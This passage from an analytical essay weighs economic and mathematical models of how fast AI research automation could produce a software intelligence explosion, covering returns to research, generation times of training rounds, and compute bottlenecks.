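*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) makes the adjustments one at a time. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows a more capable model. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They then reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find the easy algorithms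 that each new scale of hardware makes possible. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse by 2030 as software comes closer to its limits.

The upward adjustments multiply the starting value by nearly 3, and the downward ones divide the result by more than 3. Each adjustment is a judgement based on thin evidence. Without the allowance for fine-tuning and similar methods, the same calculation would give an *r* of about 0.8, and the loop would slow down instead of speed up. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their probability of roughly 60% that progress accelerates comes from the share of that range above 1, about 58%, so it reflects uncertainty about *r* more than evidence that *r* is high.

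Davidson and Houlden's results also depend on a sudden jump in speed at the start. They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that this would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden take that average to mean software progress alone would be about 10 times faster, since they attribute half of recent progress to computing power. Other methods gave them figures such as 15 and 21. They settled on a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

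They also assume that software had recently been doubling every three months. An eightfold speed-up would cut this to about 11 days. On their median assumptions, AI software would therefore double in less than two weeks as soon as the research was fully automated, before the feedback had any effect. The feedback adds little at first. With their median values, in which λ is 0.6 and computing power for experiments limits what extra researchers can achieve, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

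The main result is a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in one year, and about 20% that ten years would. The simulated progress comes from software alone, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress. At one doubling every three months, those six years contain 24 doublings, and compressing them into one year means one every 15 days. That is close to the scenario's two-week doubling, but it applies to AI software and does not directly measure the growth of knowledge in other fields.

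The doubling time also depends on the unit. In this model, software "doubles" when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. Effective compute, a more familiar measure, treats gains in training efficiency as extra computing power. Davidson and Houlden equate three years of recent progress with a thousandfold rise in effective compute, or about ten doublings. If that progress took one year, it could be described as doubling about every five weeks in effective compute or every two weeks in the model's unit.

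Progress in the simulation eventually slows because *r* falls with each doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden put that ceiling between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times the efficiency of the first fully automated system. They reason that a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations over a lifetime, while such a system might take 10<sup>28</sup> to train, so a ten-thousandfold gain would only match human learning. The rest of the estimate comes from ways an AI system might learn better than people, and they say it involves a fair amount of guesswork.

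The simulation's estimates describe what might happen in a laboratory where AI has already replaced every researcher and work never pauses for people to understand the results, check safety or assess legal risks. A version in which AI takes over gradually leads to broadly similar conclusions.

### While people still do part of the work

The equation can also describe partial automation. Let *s* be the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If AI does all the research and its output grows with the number of copies, *s* is 1. If people still do much of the work, *s* is usually smaller, because better AI speeds up only some of the tasks. The growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>*s*λ−β</sup>, so progress accelerates if *r* multiplied by *s* is greater than 1.

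Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop was in 2026. They put *r* at about 1, because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort behind them had been tripling every year. To estimate the remaining factor, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. A doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this scale. With *r* at 1, those points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain its own acceleration, which is about 15% more effort per point.

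Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey about a newer model, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by nearly half, less than the required 100%.

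Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which supports that conclusion. However, 9% is an average since early 2025, and each further point appears to bring a larger gain.

The threshold is no more certain than the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that run from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for everything that goes into a modern one. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in effort, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which the loop would already have crossed. One study found 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models, which would put the threshold at about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation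 assumes, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Partial automation can also produce a burst of progress that looks like an explosion and then stops. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI will probably be better at improving parts of the work where results are easy to check. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

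*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the loop with the spread of an infection. Its "recursive reproduction number" is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, multiplied by the share of it that survives the development process, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Each small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if this number is above 1, while its effects die away if the number is below 1.

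The share of the gain that survives depends on the whole laboratory, not only on its AI. Human reviewers may hold up good ideas, for example, or the laboratory may lack the capacity to test them. Suppose that improvements would bring twice the gain needed to offset rising difficulty if nothing were lost. If 40% of the gain survives, the reproduction number is 0.8. If better procedures raise the share to 60%, the reproduction number becomes 1.2, and the loop starts to amplify itself without any change in the AI. A laboratory with efficient human reviewers could therefore pass the threshold of 1 before one that had removed people but produced mostly unusable results.

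More staff or more money can speed up progress in this model without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress, including the faster work that Anthropic has reported, is therefore weak evidence that the number has passed the threshold of 1. Amplification just above 1 would also be hard to tell from ordinary progress, because it is so gradual at first.

### Help from other sectors

An AI laboratory also draws on the rest of the economy. Better AI can help engineers design chips, and it can earn money for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links between sectors. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops overcomes diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI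 does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

Loops that are too weak individually can thus be strong enough together. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths add up, and the total has to exceed 1. They estimate the software loop at about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply more than 0.44. They do not estimate the economic loops, partly because nobody has good figures for how much a given advance in AI adds to economic output.

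Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with better odds are also slower, because they depend on building machines and factories. A loop that starts with a doubling time measured in years can accelerate for years and still be far from doubling every two weeks. Including the rest of the economy therefore makes an eventual explosion more likely in these models, but does less to reach the speed the scenario requires.

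### Many small innovations

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where such a loop would run when they debated the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time. He argued that a few deep insights might be enough to build a mind that could then improve its own design, and cited the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar in design. Hanson replied that most technologies, including software, advance through many small innovations that people around the world make and copy from one another. He argued that a project relying on its own improvements would be competing with everyone else's combined.

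Hanson's argument is a strong objection to a sudden takeover by one small team, but a weaker one to acceleration across a whole industry. Burtsev's model helps to explain why. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they reach 1.1. Many small innovations from around the world could then add up to an explosion that no single organisation controls. Corporate secrecy would weaken these links, and each transfer takes time.

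Recent estimates of *r* are closer to Hanson's picture of innovation than to Yudkowsky's. They treat progress as the accumulated work of a growing number of researchers and extend the trend smoothly. They don't account for the possibility that a single insight could transform AI. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this, and say that their model gives too little probability to extreme outcomes in both directions, since AI research could also reach a dead end.

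### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence for diminishing returns. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found that a steady rate of progress in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole needs ever more research. Thorstad uses this evidence to argue that a self-improving AI system's improvements would soon slow down.

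The chip industry, however, also provides the best reply. Research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. This gives an *r* of about 5, so ideas about chips became much harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop a loop in which better chips would have done the research in proportion to their power. No such loop existed, because people designed the chips. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues shows that β is above zero, but the case against an explosion requires β to be larger than λ.

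Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in what computers can do. In chess, for example, a program's rating rises by a roughly constant amount each time computing power doubles. The Epoch Capabilities Index behaves similarly. But such scales don't show how useful each additional point is. The loop can still sustain itself if a constant number of points doubles research effort, so the estimate of 15% per point matters more than the shape of the curve.

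His argument about the burden of proof holds up better against these replies. The estimates for AI software cluster around the threshold, their ranges include values well below it, and the highest ones come from the fields least like the training of large models. Nobody has shown that *r* stays above 1 as the easy improvements run out, and anyone who expects a lasting acceleration has to show this.

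Bloom and colleagues' results are more troubling for the claim about world knowledge than for the claim about AI. Their figures imply an *r* of about one-third for the American economy as a whole, with productivity as the measure of progress. If AI researchers became available to every field and their number doubled every two weeks, productivity would eventually double about every six weeks at that value of *r*. For productivity to double every two weeks, research effort would have to double in less than five days.

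## How long each round of improvement takes

In the standard growth equation, every improvement, however small, speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In a laboratory, a better training method can't help AI do research until a model has been trained with it, tested and put to work. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second. Steps that short are hard to hear, so a continuous model works well enough, but the steps in AI development can last for months.

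### Growth in steps

In Ord's model, *A*<sub>*n*</sub> is the capability of the AI after *n* rounds, and each round adds an amount *f* that depends on the capability at its start:

*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Round *n* takes time *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, which can vary from round to round. If the gain per round is the square of the current capability, and capability starts at 1, continuous growth makes capability infinite in the time of one round. If growth instead comes in steps, capability is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the first five rounds, and it remains finite after every later round.

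Singular growth, in which capability passes every finite level by a certain date, always requires the generation time to fall towards zero. Either one round must add an infinite amount or infinitely many rounds must finish before that date. Every gain in the model is finite, so infinitely many rounds are needed. But if every round takes at least a day, for example, at most 365 fit into a year.

It must also fall fast enough for the sum of all the *T*<sub>*n*</sub> to be finite, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Rounds that halve in length each time, as in Solomonoff's model, meet this condition, but rounds that last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on do not.

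The other requirement is that capability grows without limit. This is much easier to meet, since even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to more than any finite number. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold, and that exceeding one can't make up for failing the other. In one of his examples, each round multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>, but round lengths shrink only as 1/*n*, so there is no singularity. In another, each round adds only 1/*n* to *A*, but round lengths shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, and capability goes to infinity at a finite date.

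Growth can be faster than exponential even if every round takes the same amount of time. If each round in the squaring example takes 90 days, the average doubling time is 90 days in the first round, then 57, 32, 17 and 8 days in the next four. It drops below two weeks in the fifth round. Doubling every two weeks therefore doesn't require two-week rounds, but longer rounds must each produce very large gains. The fifth round in this example improves the AI about 1,800-fold.

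Rising growth rates are also weaker evidence of an approaching singularity than they seem. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the usual equation would suggest that the measure will become infinite by some date. Ord points out that if the same pattern continued forever, the measure would grow by a factor of roughly *e*<sup>0.05*t*²</sup> after *t* months, which is always finite.

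Some measures can become infinite even when the improvement is small. If a system goes from 99% to 100% reliability on a fixed set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. It measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. An infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

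### What a two-week doubling requires

For anything to double every 14 days on average, a round of *T* days has to multiply it by 2<sup>*T*/14</sup>.

| Length of a round | Rounds in a year | Gain needed in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | about 7,400 times |
| 90 days | 4 | about 86 times |
| 30 days | 12 | about 4.4 times |
| 14 days | 26 | 2 times |
| 7 days | 52 | about 41% |
| 1 day | 365 | about 5% |

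Recent gains are far smaller than the table's figures for long rounds. Epoch AI estimates that training algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, or about 31% more efficient in 90 days. Davidson and Houlden assume a faster rate for software, one doubling every three months, but a 90-day round needs a factor of 86 rather than 2. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 4.5 points, an 86-fold gain would be about 29 points. That is nearly twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

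A laboratory can overlap its rounds, for instance by starting a new 90-day training run every month. New models then appear monthly, but each still takes 90 days to train, and its results can help only with runs that start after its training ends. The interval between releases can therefore be much shorter than the generation time.

More researchers or chips can't fully make up for a long delay either. In Burtsev's model, each development cycle can multiply an extra improvement by at most the recursive reproduction number, however much effort the laboratory puts in. His scale of capability is logarithmic, so with a reproduction number of 2, an unexpected 10% gain in efficiency could become at most a 21% gain after one cycle and 46% after two. Two cycles take about six months if each lasts 90 days. Faster amplification needs either a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

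### The parts of a round

A round begins with ideas and small experiments, and AI has probably shortened this part more than any other. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. That would be 33 days of continuous work for one agent, so the calendar time depends on how many agents can usefully work in parallel.

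People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A laboratory that can't trust small experiments has to run larger and slower ones, which makes each round longer.

Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. With a 52-fold speed-up, an experiment that used to take an hour finishes in just over a minute. The code for a laboratory's largest training runs probably has much less room for improvement, since engineers have already spent years on it.

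The first long phase of training is pre-training, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text and other data. According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020, but GPT-4 took 95, Llama 3.1-405B took 89 and Grok 3, from February 2025, took 90. EXAONE 4.0, a smaller model from July 2025, took 133. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which is the opposite of what the Zeno condition requires.

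Long training runs reflect developers' choices more than the minimum time technically required. Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation as training GPT-4, but slightly less time. Its developer, xAI, could have used the same chips to train a model of GPT-4's size in about five days, but trained a much larger one instead. Long runs also get more computation out of a limited number of chips.

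Long training runs have a drawback, because a developer who starts earlier has to use older methods and hardware. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile at recent rates of progress. Its figures fit the rule that the best length is the time in which algorithms and chips together become about 2.7 times as cost-effective. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every two weeks, the same rule would shorten the best length to about 20 days.

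After pre-training, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Forethought noted in March 2025 that training after pre-training was becoming longer and more important. Comparable figures for how long reinforcement learning takes in recent language models are hard to find. In Epoch AI's data on older game-playing systems, it took one day for AlphaZero and 296 days for OpenAI Five.

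Reinforcement learning on long tasks may be hard to shorten. If each attempt takes an hour and training requires 500 updates, each building on the last, the process takes about 21 days, even with thousands of attempts running in parallel. Some overlap between attempts and updates would reduce this, and faster chips would shorten each attempt, but more chips of the same speed would not help much.

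There is less public evidence about how long testing takes than about any other part of a round. Automated tests can run in parallel, and Anthropic already uses Claude to look for defects in every proposed change to its code. But tests also have to get harder as models improve. The best systems once succeeded about 20% of the time on CORE-Bench, which checks whether AI can reproduce published research. Fifteen months later, it was too easy for the best systems. If every round improved AI 86-fold, evaluators might need new tests for each round, and would have to finish them before the round could end.

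Deployment can be quick, since the loop needs only the laboratory's own staff or agents to start using the new model. Anthropic's charts show a period of internal access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release. They also include Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, so the company used at least four models between November 2025 and May 2026. In March 2025, Forethought had estimated that new frontier models usually arrived one to two years apart. Anthropic's models arrived faster than that, but their names don't show how long each one took to develop, or whether the company trained it from scratch.

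Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Until laboratories report these times, outsiders can estimate that one large part of a round takes about three months, but they have to guess at much of the rest.

### Improvements that need no full retraining

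Developers can make some improvements without waiting for a new model. They can improve the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory, and test the result within hours. They can also fine-tune an existing model, which means adjusting it with a short period of extra training. A model can also use more computing power when it answers, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts.

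Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements of this kind were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation on particular tasks, and occasionally about a hundredfold increase. At a two-week doubling time, growth reaches fivefold in 32 days and a hundredfold in 93. A laboratory could therefore keep to the required pace for a while by finding one fivefold improvement a month, provided that each added to the last and helped with AI research in general, but gains on particular tasks give little reason to expect that.

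Ord argues that the fastest improvement loops would soon run out of gains. The loops he considers range from seconds for redesigning scaffolding, through months for better pre-training, to decades for replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffolding still depends on the same underlying model, so he thinks its gains are very unlikely to continue for long. If a new base model arrived every 90 days and fast methods brought a fivefold gain in between, each new model would still have to bring a 17-fold gain to sustain a doubling every two weeks.

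Using more computing power at answer time leaves less for other research. Ten attempts at each problem use about ten times as many chips as one. Longer reasoning also makes each answer slower. These techniques raise what a given model can do, but they contribute to further self-improvement only if the better answers lead to better or more efficient methods, or provide training material for the next model.

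A system that learned continually from its own work would come closest to the continuous equation, because it could use each lesson immediately. Ord lists continual learning among the skills that a system could lack even with an unlimited time horizon. If a continually learning system worked, it would change while testers were evaluating it, and the laboratory would have to decide how much it could change before someone checked it again.

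### Trading capability for shorter training

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to train new models faster. A method that halves the computation needed for training can produce a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in about half the time. This answers a natural objection to an intelligence explosion, that training each new generation of AI takes months however quickly AI researchers think.

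The note estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double. With retraining, the laboratory needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to halve the training time instead of making the model more capable. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more improvement. If one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so it slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

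The calculation assumes that training times shorten gradually as AI takes over research. The note also includes a simple simulation in which AI suddenly automates research while training still takes months. In the simulation, capability eventually becomes infinite, and the table gives the time this takes.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
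|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long in these cases, but never prevents it. However, the simulation has a single system rather than separate generations of AI. Half of the computing power continually adds to that system's training, and its research ability rises immediately as the total grows. No model has to finish training before it can help, so the generation time is effectively zero and the result can be infinite. Ord's theorem implies that a version with separate models and a minimum length for each training run could not produce an infinite result.

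The argument about trading capability for speed holds up better. Suppose the first round takes 90 days, each round doubles the software's efficiency, and the length of a round halves with every six doublings. After 16 rounds, which take just under two years, the next round takes about 14 days. The rounds shorten by the same proportion each time, so they meet the Zeno condition, and infinitely many of them would finish within another 130 days.

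Forethought's reply is therefore compatible with Ord's condition, as long as the rounds can keep getting shorter. The earlier Forethought report on AI research suggests that training runs "could eventually approach zero duration". Ord expects them to reach a minimum first, and he has the better case because every run needs sequential steps, each of which takes time. But a two-week doubling doesn't need runs of zero length. Cutting a 90-day run to 14 days takes a 6.4-fold gain in efficiency, or about 20 months of progress at Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year. The laboratory would have to give up the better model that the same gain could have produced, so retraining makes the scenario harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

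### When rounds stop getting shorter

The more serious obstacle for the scenario may be the part of each round that can't shrink. Suppose that 14 of the original 90 days are spent on tests or other work that more efficient training can't speed up, while the other 76 still halve with every six doublings. After 16 rounds, a round takes 26 days, instead of the 14 it would take if all 90 days could shrink. Later rounds approach 14 days but never reach it. If each round still doubles the software's efficiency, the doubling time levels off at about two weeks.

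Ord considers a trajectory of this general kind quite plausible. Progress starts out exponential, at a pace set by human researchers, and accelerates as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster pace, then levels off as capability approaches some ceiling. Of the explanations for a lasting two-week doubling, this one fits most naturally with recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't require anyone to deliberately hold progress at that speed.

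A steady two-week doubling time requires each round to multiply capability by the same factor, and a minimum round length alone doesn't ensure that. Even with a minimum, the doubling time would fall below two weeks if the returns parameter stayed above 1, and lengthen if it stayed below. The minimum also has no known reason to be 14 days. If it were 30 days and each round still doubled capability, the software would grow about 4,000-fold in a year instead of 67 million-fold.

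## Computing power, experiments and data as limits

A laboratory could cut its rounds of improvement to two weeks and still make little progress in each, because researchers cannot reliably predict which changes to a training method will help and have to test them on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing power for the final training of its models and 90% for experimental work.

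Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a day. With 100 researchers, each can run one experiment a day. If AI raises the number of researchers to 100,000 and the chips stay the same, each can run only one experiment every three years or so. The extra researchers can still help by choosing better experiments, but it is unclear how far this can make up for the shortage of chips.

### Labour and machines in one formula

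Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Research effort *E*, the input in the growth equation for software, then depends on experimental computing power *K* and on cognitive labour *L*, which can be human or artificial:

*E* = [γ*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of computing power. The elasticity σ measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets a limit. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>.

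The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and computing power stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Labour rises 1,000-fold | Labour rises a million-fold | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (good substitutes) | about 330 times | about 320,000 times | none |
| 1 (neutral) | 32 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 0.83 (slightly poor substitutes) | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
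| 0.7 (poor substitutes) | 4.5 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 (very poor substitutes) | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this function with the growth equation to find when software progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the returns parameter *r* has to exceed 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by 1 − γ has to exceed 1, so *r* must be above 2 if computing power has half the weight. If σ is below 1, effort runs into its limit, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

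The limit can prevent a two-week doubling even before ideas get harder to find. Suppose again that software doubles every 120 days when AI takes over the research, and that progress is proportional to effort. If σ is 0.7, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could shorten the doubling time only to about 24 days. If σ is 0.83, they could shorten it to just under four days. But with effort at its limit and an *r* of 1.2, each doubling would take about 78% longer than the one before, so the doubling time would be back above two weeks within three doublings.

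### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu also made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI laboratories. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each firm's mix of inputs changed with prices. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more of it per employee.

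Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labour and computing power good substitutes.

But researchers may learn little about a large language model from experiments on a much smaller one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the laboratory's largest models. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

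The two estimates conflict because they define the input differently, and the prices of the two inputs moved in opposite directions. The share of spending that went to wages fell, so the laboratories spent a larger share on the input under either definition. If the input is computation, they shifted spending towards something that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. The cost of a near-frontier experiment, however, rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. If large experiments are the input, the larger share spent on them suggests that the laboratories couldn't do without them.

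Whitfill and Wu think the first version has better data, but they point out that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate. Instead, the estimate changed completely. The data are also too weak to settle the matter. No yearly figures for research computing were available, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would have little effect on the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, it could distort both. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant for a decade.

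Even the more optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error about 0.1), slightly below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories should randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams receive, or at least ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

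Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take the neutral case as a baseline and estimate the weight of computing power from its share of research spending, which they put at roughly two-thirds in leading laboratories. A thousandfold rise in labour would then raise effort only 10-fold, and *r* would have to exceed 3 for software to accelerate on fixed hardware. All their estimates for vision, game-playing and language software fall below this threshold, although their central estimates for all three were above 1 before the adjustment. Spending shares measure the weight correctly only if laboratories buy in competitive markets and choose their inputs well, which is doubtful when one company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips.

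Recent theoretical work doesn't resolve the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace human labour in research but leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It acknowledges that its results therefore don't cover the case where a shortage of computing power prevents an explosion.

### Doing more with the same chips

Epoch AI based its computing objection on evidence from manufacturing. One study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that, if AI research were similar, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency rose tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a detailed reply.

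One reply is that factory data are a poor guide. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In the long run, inputs become easier to substitute because firms can reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. A factory might need years to reorganise, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might do so in days or weeks.

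The history of AI also counts against a very low σ. Since the early 2010s, computing power for AI experiments has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If computing power and researchers were very poor substitutes, the shortage of researchers should have kept the extra computing power from helping much. This argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown in the same way.

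The more practical replies concern how a laboratory could learn more from the chips it has:

- **Smaller experiments.** If tests at a thousandth of full scale predict the results of full-sized training, the laboratory can run a thousand small tests for the price of one large run.
- **Better-chosen experiments.** AI researchers could think longer before each test, design it more carefully, and stop it as soon as the outcome is clear. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that AI progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.
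- **More efficient software.** If an algorithm needs half as much computation to reach the same ability, the same chips can run twice as many tests at that level.

Each reduction in the size of experiments brings a large gain, but only once. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small tests doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. If progress needed the number of useful tests to double every two weeks on the same chips, the size of the tests relative to the largest models would have to halve every two weeks. After 20 weeks, they would be about a thousandth of their original relative size.

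Some improvements may not show up at small scale at all. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also need the most computing power to find and confirm. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which efficiency also improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms stop helping once they need more computing power than is available.

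However, laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for other kinds. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, but past results can't show how much they would find.

The gain from more efficient software is harder to assess because a laboratory can use it in two ways. It can run more experiments at the old level of capability, or it can build a more capable model with the same chips. In the second case, a near-frontier experiment that uses 1% of the computing power of the largest run still uses 1%, so the laboratory can run only as many of them as before.

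Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on near-frontier experiments alone. But the total supply of chips grew each year, so the evidence doesn't show how well researchers would improve algorithms if it stopped growing.

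Recent gains are also modest by the scenario's standard. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent whose discoveries cut the training time of a language model by 1%. At a doubling every two weeks, 1% growth takes about five hours. Much faster gains have occurred in narrow fields. Forethought cites an OpenAI analysis in which the training efficiency of systems for the video game Dota doubled every 25 days, though the analysis was rough and covered only a short period.

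Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. Computing power would then limit progress only weakly at first, and much more after labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The estimate relies heavily on the untested judgement that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress by more than 30 times. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would increase a hundred-thousandfold within a year without more hardware. Even that would mean one doubling about every three weeks.

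### How fast the hardware can grow

Real laboratories can add to their stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues collect recent growth rates for the main inputs, and the table shows them as doubling times.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Compared with two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | about 3.3 times | 7 months | 15 times as long |
| Computation used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4–5 times | 5–6 months | 11–13 times as long |
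| Staff at leading laboratories, 2023–2025 | 2–3 times | 8–12 months | 16–26 times as long |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 times | 8 months | 16 times as long |

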